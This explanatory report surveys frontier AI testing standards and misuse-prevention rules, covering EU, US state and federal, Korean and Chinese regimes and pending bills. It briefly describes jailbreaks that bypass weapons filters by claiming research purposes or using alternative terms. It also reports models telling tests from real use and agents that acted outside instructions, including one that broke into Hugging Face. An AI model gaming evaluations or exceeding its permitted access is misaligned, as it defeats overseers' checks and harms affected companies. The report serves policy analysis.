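# Testing standards and misuse-prevention rules for frontier AI: what they require and how far they reduce harm

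## What testing standards and misuse-prevention rules are

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time, such as the recent systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Different laws identify them by the computing power used in training, the developer's revenue, or what the model can do in tests. Governments and developers try to limit harm from these models mainly through testing standards and misuse-prevention rules. A testing standard is a rule or agreed practice that specifies what must be measured about a model, how to measure it, who does the measuring, and who sees the results. A misuse-prevention rule is a law, contract term or access control meant to stop people from using a model to do harm.

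A testing standard need not state which result is good enough. Brundage's *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* uses "standard" more strictly, to mean a detailed agreement on what counts as safe and secure enough, comparable to the limits on contaminants in food. Frontier AI has few such agreements so far. Under most of its standards, developers have to measure something but decide for themselves whether the result is good enough.

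### How the two instruments act on one dangerous model

A developer that has trained a model with a good command of virology may want to know whether it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Testers use substitutes for a real attempt, which could breach the Biological Weapons Convention and national security law. Some ask the model the questions that a laboratory worker would face. Others measure uplift, or how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already have. In an uplift study, one group uses the model while a comparison group has only the internet, and both attempt a harmless procedure that resembles the dangerous one, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, cites a question-based test in which OpenAI's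 o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols.

A test score does not prevent misuse by itself, but it can trigger action if it reaches a threshold, the test result or model property at which extra duties or protections apply. Many large developers set their own thresholds in a safety framework, a published document that says which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Above the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, technical measures meant to stop the model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusal or a filter on requests and answers. It can also control access by checking who its customers are and closing the accounts of people who break its terms.

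In 2025, developers followed this sequence less closely. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections although its tests had found no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, because it could not rule out that further testing would find such evidence. OpenAI made a similar precautionary choice for GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent, and Google DeepMind added protections after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early-warning alert. In these cases, developers applied safeguards more because of uncertainty than because of a definitive test result. This shows caution, but it also suggests that the tests were too coarse to determine whether the models had reached the thresholds.

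The safeguards have gaps. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past them, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have bypassed filters on weapons topics by claiming a legitimate research purpose or using alternative terms. Access controls do little for an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and run it outside the developer's control. Even a block that works perfectly on one model may achieve little because of displacement, in which a person blocked by one model or supplier turns to another.

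### Where the ideas came from

Tying restrictions on a model to its test results goes back to a 2023 white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 24 authors in all, from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. *Frontier AI Regulation* argued that frontier models are hard to regulate for three reasons: dangerous abilities can appear unpredictably and go unnoticed, developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model after release, and models spread quickly through open release, imitation or theft. For example, Meta gave approved researchers access to the parameters of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

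The paper called for expert bodies to write safety standards, for regulators to be able to see what developers were doing, and for a mechanism to make developers comply. It also outlined how restrictions could increase with assessed risk, using examples from biology.

| Assessed risk to the public | Example | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary and some high-school biology questions | Nothing beyond what other AI rules require |
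| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that reads and combines scientific papers as well as a person, without new insights | Limit transfers of the model to high-risk parties and monitor closely, for perhaps 12 months |
| Some severe risks, some safe uses | An assistant that helps to create vaccines and, without safeguards, could predict which pathogens would escape them | Check customers' identity, prohibit certain applications, restrict further training by customers |
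| Severe risks that the developer cannot reduce with confidence | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture by itself | Withhold the model, protect it from theft, consider deleting it |

Anderljung and colleagues counted an ability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raised the risk over what people could do without it, which is the idea behind uplift. They did not expect self-regulation to be enough and discussed fines and, for the riskiest activities, licences. They also warned that premature rules could entrench immature science and favour established firms. They conceded that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a regulator to use.

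The measures that followed were still mostly voluntary. Under President Biden, leading companies agreed to promote safe development by sharing details of their models with a new division of the US Commerce Department (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers signed commitments to publish safety frameworks, and 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. By November 2026, the Commerce Department division had a new name, a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and it had stopped publishing its research. By then, the EU and California had written parts of the voluntary practice into law.

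### Four types of scheme

Either instrument can be compulsory or optional, which gives four types.

The EU's AI Act is the clearest current example of mandatory testing. It sets safety requirements for general-purpose models, and a code of practice describes how developers of the most advanced ones can meet them through evaluations, risk assessment and reports of serious incidents. Developers can decline to sign the code, but they must still meet the Act's requirements. The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

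The United States relies on voluntary testing. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House had finalised a framework for testing how well advanced American models can hack. A month later, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the White House had still not released the text. Without it, outsiders cannot tell what developers have agreed to measure, or whether anyone has measured it.

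The newest example of a mandatory misuse rule is the EU's ban on AI systems that generate sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Besides tools built to make such images, the ban covers systems that a company puts on the market without reasonable safety measures against them, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). A general-purpose image generator with weak safeguards could therefore fall under the ban.

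Voluntary misuse rules are the most familiar type, since anyone who has opened a chatbot account has agreed to some. Developers commonly publish an acceptable-use policy with a new model, listing what customers may not do, and some restrict certain cybersecurity and biology products to organisations they have vetted. These terms bind customers but are voluntary for the developer, which chooses what to forbid and how hard to look for violations.

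### The harms at issue

The debate centers on three kinds of misuse, which differ in how much harm is already visible. With biological and chemical weapons, people worry that a model could give amateurs the practical know-how they lack. Bengio and colleagues found the evidence mixed: earlier uplift studies showed small effects or none, while a more recent one found that models without the relevant safeguards helped substantially on stand-in tasks. Some experts think that obtaining equipment and regulated materials, and carrying out the procedures, is still harder than getting the know-how.

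Misuse of AI for cyberattacks is further along. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose models, mostly to speed up or scale up methods they had before. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws, so a rule that blocks it outright would also hinder them, which is much less of a problem with nerve agents.

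Sexual imagery made without consent is the harm with the most victims on record, though systematic data on its extent are scarce. The best-known case involves xAI's chatbot, Grok. An update to its image-editing tools let users generate obscene images of real people, and regulators opened investigations, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). Developers' safety frameworks give this harm less attention than weapons or hacking, perhaps partly because even a modest image model can produce such images.

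Misuse rules are designed for people who use a model as a tool to do harm, so they fit badly where a model acts on its own. Testing is better suited to that case. Anderljung and colleagues already asked for tests of how reliably a model does what its user or developer intends, and several safety frameworks include autonomous behaviour. But Anderljung and colleagues expected such tests to be harder than tests of dangerous abilities, and the difficulty has grown because models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Testing what a model can do on request also shows little about what it will do unasked.

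Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of human control. By the summer, AI agents acting outside their instructions had breached several companies. These breaches fall well short of a permanent loss of control, but they make the February judgement look less secure. Governments and companies are now extending voluntary schemes to cover such incidents. In December the White House and six companies set dates for internal controls against models that enter computer systems in unexpected ways, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Testing standards and misuse-prevention rules are even less able to address job losses and people's growing reliance on AI for their decisions.

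### Three grades of evidence

Claims that these instruments "work" can mean three things, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

The least demanding claim is that the developer followed the rule by running the test, publishing the result and installing the filter. Brundage, who was also an author of the 2023 white paper, names three sources for this kind of evidence: the company's own disclosures, outside assessment, and protection for whistleblowers. The most thorough outside assessment is a third-party audit, in which an external body with access to non-public information checks whether a developer does what a standard or its own framework says. The December agreement commits Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI to hire external auditors by the end of the year. It carries out a September 2026 accord that Duball describes in *White House, major AI developers reach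 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The auditors may establish that a company kept its promises, but their task doesn't include judging whether the promises were worth making.

A stronger claim is that the rule changed behaviour, leading a developer or user to do something they would not otherwise have done. The extra safeguards of 2025 are a plausible example, since companies added them when their own frameworks called for it. But a company cautious enough to write such a framework might have added the filters anyway. Showing that the rule changed behaviour requires some account of what would have happened without it, which compliance records do not contain.

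The most important claim is that fewer people came to harm. Changed behaviour may not reduce harm if misuse moves elsewhere. For example, a filter may block a thousand dangerous requests while the people who made them get their answers from an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues thought it was too early to assess in detail how the new legal requirements had affected developers' practices, let alone harm.

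Evidence of reduced harm is rare, and more diligent research would only partly solve this problem. One reason is that the most serious harms seldom happen. Suppose that an AI-assisted biological attack would occur once every 20 years on average without a rule, and that the rule halves this rate. The chance of five years without an attack is then about 78% without the rule and 88% with it. Someone who initially thought the rule was equally likely to halve the risk or do nothing would, after five years without an attack, put the probability that it halves the risk at about 53%. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 120 years without an attack.

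More frequent harms are often hidden. Analysts can rarely determine whether an attacker used AI, and a rise in reported cyberattacks may reflect better detection. Data on weapons programmes are often classified.

There is also no comparison group. Developers sell the same model in many countries, so a rule in one country changes the models people use in others. Companies that volunteer for a scheme probably differ from those that don't. No government has randomly assigned safeguards to some frontier developers and not others, and it is hard to imagine one doing so.

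Even a good study goes out of date quickly, because models change within months. Bengio and colleagues note that the early uplift studies had small samples and were soon outdated as models improved. A model's capabilities can also change after testing, when users find better ways of prompting it or connect it to new tools, so release-day results may not describe the same system a year later.

The effect of the EU's ban on sexual imagery should be easier to measure than that of most rules, because the harm is common, the ban has a definite starting date (2 December 2026), and victims can complain to the authorities. But a before-and-after comparison needs a count from before that date, and systematic counts are scarce.

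## Who must test frontier models, and who enforces it

By December 2026 the European Union, South Korea, China and three American states had enacted rules that make developers assess their AI models or disclose how they do it. The rules aimed at frontier models have much in common. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS, found four duties in all nine: writing a safety framework, assessing a model's risks, acting to reduce them, and publishing the framework, with commercial secrets removed if the developer wishes. The rules differ over which models they cover, who receives the results, and what happens to developers that don't comply.

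### The European Union

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to do serious damage to health, safety, fundamental rights or society across the EU. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below this threshold. The duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

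Under Article 55, these developers must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including documented attempts to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against cyberattack, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The article doesn't set a score that models must reach, and most of the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary code of practice.

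Signatories to that chapter must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. For each one, the developer decides in advance what level of risk it would accept, tests the model against that level, and sends the AI Office a report before putting the model on the market. It must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. A first incident report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Most of this information goes to the AI Office, and developers publish a summary only where that would help to assess or reduce the risk.

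The Commission can first demand documents under Article 91. If those are not enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to the source code. Under Article 93 it can then tell the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine developers for refusing access or breaking the underlying duties. Article 101 caps these fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe up to €1.5 billion. This cap is less than half the Act's maximum for banned practices, such as making sexual imagery without consent, but far more than any American state can impose.

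### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 was signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and reserves most duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report on their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators in them. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, which a law that applied only at release would not cover. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

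A large developer also breaks the law if it departs from its own framework. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable without the state having to decide what is safe. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, explains that acting early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed. California therefore collects evidence first, trusting companies to design their own precautions and letting public bodies check their claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank usually wary of regulation, also regards mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The weakness is that each company writes its own framework, so a lawyer who wanted to limit the company's exposure would advise it to promise less.

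New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has a similar scope. It sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will receive the reports. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. CSIS found that the law lacks the whistleblower protections that most of the other schemes include, so New York will depend more on what companies choose to report.

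Legislators have disagreed most over whether to require outside checks of developers' work. New York's bill originally required them, but the signed text, which followed fierce opposition, did not. California's legislature added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Instead, both laws make developers disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Illinois kept its requirement, and under SB 315 developers will need an annual outside audit from 2028. A Michigan bill would require something similar but is far from passing.

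All three state laws target catastrophes. CSIS puts the usual threshold at 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws count only harm from a "single incident". If criminals used one model for a million separate frauds of $2,000 each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold. Nonconsensual sexual imagery falls outside the threshold for the same reason. The EU's definition of risk is broader and includes violations of rights and large-scale manipulation.

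CSIS concludes that the most demanding proposals failed, and that the ones that became law mirror what large developers were already doing. In September 2024, for example, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and it placed duties on auditors and on companies that supply computing power. Matching existing practice made the successful bills easier to pass, but it also means that full compliance with SB 53 would be weak evidence that the law had changed anyone's behaviour.

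### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 covers AI systems that were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold set by decree, and that meet further criteria. Their operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, maintain a process for handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry can order an operator that falls short to correct the problem, and disobeying the order carries a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. The fine is trivial for a company able to train a model of that size, so the ministry's leverage lies in the order itself and the publicity around it.

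China has no law that singles out frontier models by computing power or dangerous capabilities. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply instead to services that a company offers to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must pass a security assessment and register the algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The regulator can warn the provider, order changes or suspend the service, and other laws on data and network security provide for fines.

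China's technical standard for these assessments, unlike the Western rules, sets numerical pass marks. Developers draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer. The standard's list of risks covers content that offends "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct and infringement of personal rights. A model could pass easily and still give excellent instructions for breaking into a power grid if the bank contained no questions on that subject. These Measures do not cover a company that publishes a model's parameters without running a public service in China.

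| Rule | Who is covered | What they must do | Who sees the results | What backs it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with code of practice | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, plus models the Commission designates | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, secure it, report serious incidents | AI Office; the public sees summaries at most | Fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million; restriction or withdrawal of the model |
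| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each model, report incidents in 15 days | Public; Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers, as in California | Publish a safety framework, report incidents in 72 hours | Public; new state office | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
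| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of the most powerful models | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | Public; state authorities; outside auditors | Annual outside audit from 2028 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Systems above 10²⁶ operations that meet further criteria | Assess and reduce risks, manage incidents | Ministry of Science and ICT | Order to correct, then a fine of up to 30 million won |
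| China Interim Measures | Public generative AI services that could influence opinion | Pass a security assessment, register the algorithm | Cyberspace Administration | Warning, order to correct, suspension |

### Testing by agreement

Outside these laws, developers test models under voluntary commitments. The Seoul commitments to publish safety frameworks now have 20 signatories, but nobody can fine a company for breaking them. The main effect of safety frameworks may have been on legislation. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Model Transparency Framework explicitly as a proposal for legislators, which is why CSIS included it in its comparison of nine schemes. It was the only one without security measures such as protecting a model's parameters from theft, which surprised CSIS.

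Two government institutes, which both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, test models before release. The UK AI Security Institute does so by agreement with developers and has no legal power to demand a model or stop its release. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July briefing for Congress by the Congressional Research Service, reports that the early agreements gave the government access to major new models before and after release, but included no commitment to publish results and left out some frontier developers.

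The White House Accord, which six chief executives signed with President Trump in September 2026, goes further into how companies run themselves. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord does not rule out later regulation, while Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

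Besides hiring external auditors, the companies agreed in December to form internal teams to monitor model safety. CNA reports that they also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. By the same date, each company "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board review its compliance. A company that misses these dates breaks no law. Each company also chooses and pays its own auditor. Companies do the same with financial auditors, but financial auditors work to detailed public standards and answer to a regulator.

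### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. Section 3 of the order, published in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to build a two-part testing scheme.

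One part is a classified benchmark that tests how well a model can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". Publishing the test would show developers what to train for and show hostile governments which abilities worry the United States, but keeping it secret leaves developers unsure whether their models will be covered. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* contrasts the benchmark with the EU's published criteria, and another firm, Paul, Weiss, warns that the government may never release it. The benchmark also measures only hacking ability, so a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

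The other part is a voluntary framework for early access, which runs in this order:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model still under development is covered.
2. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property.
3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", for example operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model next.
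4. The developer releases the model to everyone else.

The 30-day period comes before the partners receive the model, not before the public does, and the order sets no date for public release. It also doesn't state what the government will do with its access. Just Security, a law and policy forum, relied on press reports for the likely purpose, which is to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can use the model to exploit them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the scheme could miss a dangerous model if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It adds that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would make those systems a target.

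The agencies finished the framework on 1 August, on time, but did not publish it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House previewed it to selected companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from left and right then wrote to ask for its release, arguing that secrecy entrenches the largest companies. In October, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, was still asking which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Such a restriction could hinder pre-release testing by the UK institute.

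### The exemption of open-weight models

In the one known passage of the framework, nothing in the framework is to be read as restricting open models once a developer has released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that White House officials told American companies at a closed meeting on 4 August that Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not face government testing.

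One practical reason is that the framework relies on companies wanting good relations with the American government, and Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi K3 model, has no such motive. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for such models and that the fight over restricting them was happening separately. The administration has considered other measures, including cutting off Chinese developers from American suppliers and making companies that host Chinese models liable for breaches.

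Policy is the other reason for the exemption. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, says open-source AI has a tremendous role to play, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the administration fears an oligopoly of closed AI companies more than it fears Chinese competition. Critics reply that the exemption burdens American closed models and helps Chinese ones. The exemption was a setback for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wants mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. Anthropic sells closed models, so he also has a commercial interest in the outcome.

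The wording "once released" doesn't fit open-weight models, which a developer cannot recall after a bad test result. Only testing before release can keep such a model from users, and the American scheme requires least at that stage. The EU takes the opposite approach. Its AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not those with systemic risk.

### Licensing in practice

Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Cooley also reads the order as making participation optional and creating no new civil liability.

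Critics say that events have made the order's text out of date. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, bases its argument on the sequence of events. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had requested this. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad release. Conner concedes that no single step amounts to licensing and that another administration might have acted similarly over Mythos. But he argues that a company that has watched a competitor lose its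 market will treat the next request as mandatory.

The argument is convincing for GPT-5.6. OpenAI delayed a launch it wanted and went ahead when officials agreed. It is harder to know what would have happened to a company that refused, because there is no such case on record. Section 3(c) doesn't settle this, because it limits only what section 3 authorises, and the Commerce Department's export controls rest on other law. So the order can be voluntary as written while the government controls releases by other means.

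The American arrangement lacks the protections that ordinary licensing gives applicants. A drug company knows what it has to show, gets a decision with reasons, and can challenge it in court. AI developers face a secret benchmark and an unpublished framework, and the order gives them no rights they could enforce against the government. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the result an "almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS, a business news site. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, had already suggested in June that the restrictions on Fable 5 might be a preview of how oversight would work. Conner worries more about favouritism. Without public rules, a president could hold back one company's model while a competitor's went ahead, and few people would be able to notice.

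Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed an independent regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms police themselves under government supervision. The new regulator would address some of the industry's complaints about improvised reviews and give AI companies a large say in how they are reviewed.

### Bills that would make testing mandatory

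Several bills would replace this arrangement with law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describe two more.

| Bill and main sponsors | Who would test | What the government could do | Stage in early December 2026 |
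|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer, Democrat; Lawler, Republican) | The NSA, in 30 days, with a possible 30 more | Make release depend on carrying out its recommendations | Introduced 10 November, in committee |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer and Jacobs, Democrats; Maloy, Republican) | Government evaluators placed inside companies | Set safety standards, block release, limit the pace of development | Discussion draft |
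| MONITOR Act (Schiff, Democrat) | Independent verification organisations | License each advanced model before release | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan, Democrat) | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but set no binding safety standards | Rework of a July bill |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Democrat; Moran, Republican) | Nobody; developers must be able to stop their systems | Order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day | Introduced 23 July, in committee |

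The American AI Security Act is the closest thing to a compulsory version of the executive order. Before first releasing a covered model, and again after substantial changes, developers would have to give the NSA the model and information on its training, safety tests and planned release. The review would cover whether the model could help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons, which the order's benchmark leaves out. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This protects companies from delays, but an overstretched NSA would in effect approve models by default.

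The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of the five. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The act would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI systems that help to build their successors. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three they compare, and say its main weakness is delay. Apart from emergency orders to halt a model, most of it would take effect only after 18 months, when developers may have replaced their models several times.

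The Kill Switch Act might not have applied to the event that prompted it. Its sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. That breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that a company offers to others, and an incident would be reportable only if it happened outside structured testing.

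Josh Gottheimer argues for compulsory review on the grounds that officials should examine powerful models before users get them, and that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to do this for the government. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that oversight becomes harder as models improve because it is more difficult to understand why they act as they do. Conner argues that a statute could limit the government through disclosure and court review, which the present arrangement lacks. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, shows how this might work. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the Commerce Secretary would have to justify an emergency order at a hearing, a court could review the order, and no federal official could restrict a model as an imminent catastrophic risk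 by any other route. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million each per day.

Cairncross says regulation would strangle the industry and be out of date within 48 hours of passing. The concern about speed applies somewhat to a law that names particular tests or scores, but much less to the American AI Security Act, which would fix only the duty to hand over the model and let the NSA change its tests as often as it liked. A better objection is that the government may not have enough people who can do the testing. CAISI is small and still has no permanent leader, and Khan complained in June that the administration had not hired the experts it needed. A compulsory 30-day review by a few testers could delay every release and find few problems.

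Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei published his own outline on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, it includes independent testing, government power to block unsafe models, and a possible 60- to 90-day wait before a company may use a powerful new model to develop the next one. Representative Greg Casar replied that slowing down was not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

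### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers in November, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The new Congress meets in January. Ted Lieu, who wants his shutdown bill passed before then, will be in the House leadership that sets its agenda. A new cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus already has more than two dozen House members.

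President Trump can veto any bill Democrats pass, and he has resisted anything that might slow the industry. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so if every member votes, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor. Trahan may go ahead with the revised FRONTIER Act without Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the original with her. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's forecast, identifies openings for bipartisan legislation but calls its scope and timing uncertain. Democrats are also divided over procedure, since some incoming committee leaders oppose a special AI panel that would take over part of their jurisdiction.

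Congress has not pre-empted state AI rules, meaning it has passed no law that overrides them. In 2025 it dropped a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funds for states with laws he considered onerous, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. In June 2026, Roll Call (2026) reported on a draft by Obernolte and Trahan that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years.

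The July FRONTIER Act was narrower. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, but those areas still cover most of what California, New York and Illinois require. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to this in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, and also criticised the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. Trahan's November revision made federal rules a floor that would override only weaker state laws. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that made federal standards a ceiling, and Hashim and colleagues found that none of the three bills they compared would override stronger state laws. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress.

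## Rules against misuse, and how they are enforced

Testing rules bind a model's developer, while misuse-prevention rules apply more widely, to companies that offer AI systems, the people who use them, and the buyers and sellers of materials an attacker would need. The enforcers have very different powers.

| Who must comply | Main rules | Who enforces them | Heaviest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
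| Companies offering AI systems in the EU | Prohibited practices in Article 5 of the AI Act | AI Office, national authorities, courts | Fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Anyone with an account | The developer's usage policy | The developer | Closure of the account |
| Anyone who commits a crime with a model's help | Computer-crime, fraud and sexual-image laws | Police and prosecutors | Prison |
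| Customers who want the strongest abilities | Identity checks and vetted-access programmes | The developer | Refusal or loss of access |
| Developers and customers handling a controlled model | Export controls | US Commerce and Justice Departments | Prison and fines |
| Federally funded researchers in the US | Policy on screening DNA orders | Federal funding agencies | Up to five years without federal funding |

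### Companies that offer AI systems

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some practices outright. According to an overview in The National Law Review, these include manipulative techniques, social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, indiscriminate collection of facial images, and most live identification of people in public by police. The original bans have applied since February 2025. None of them concerns weapons or hacking, which the EU leaves to developers' testing duties and member states' criminal law.

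In July 2026 the EU added AI-made sexual imagery to the list. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Another clause covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

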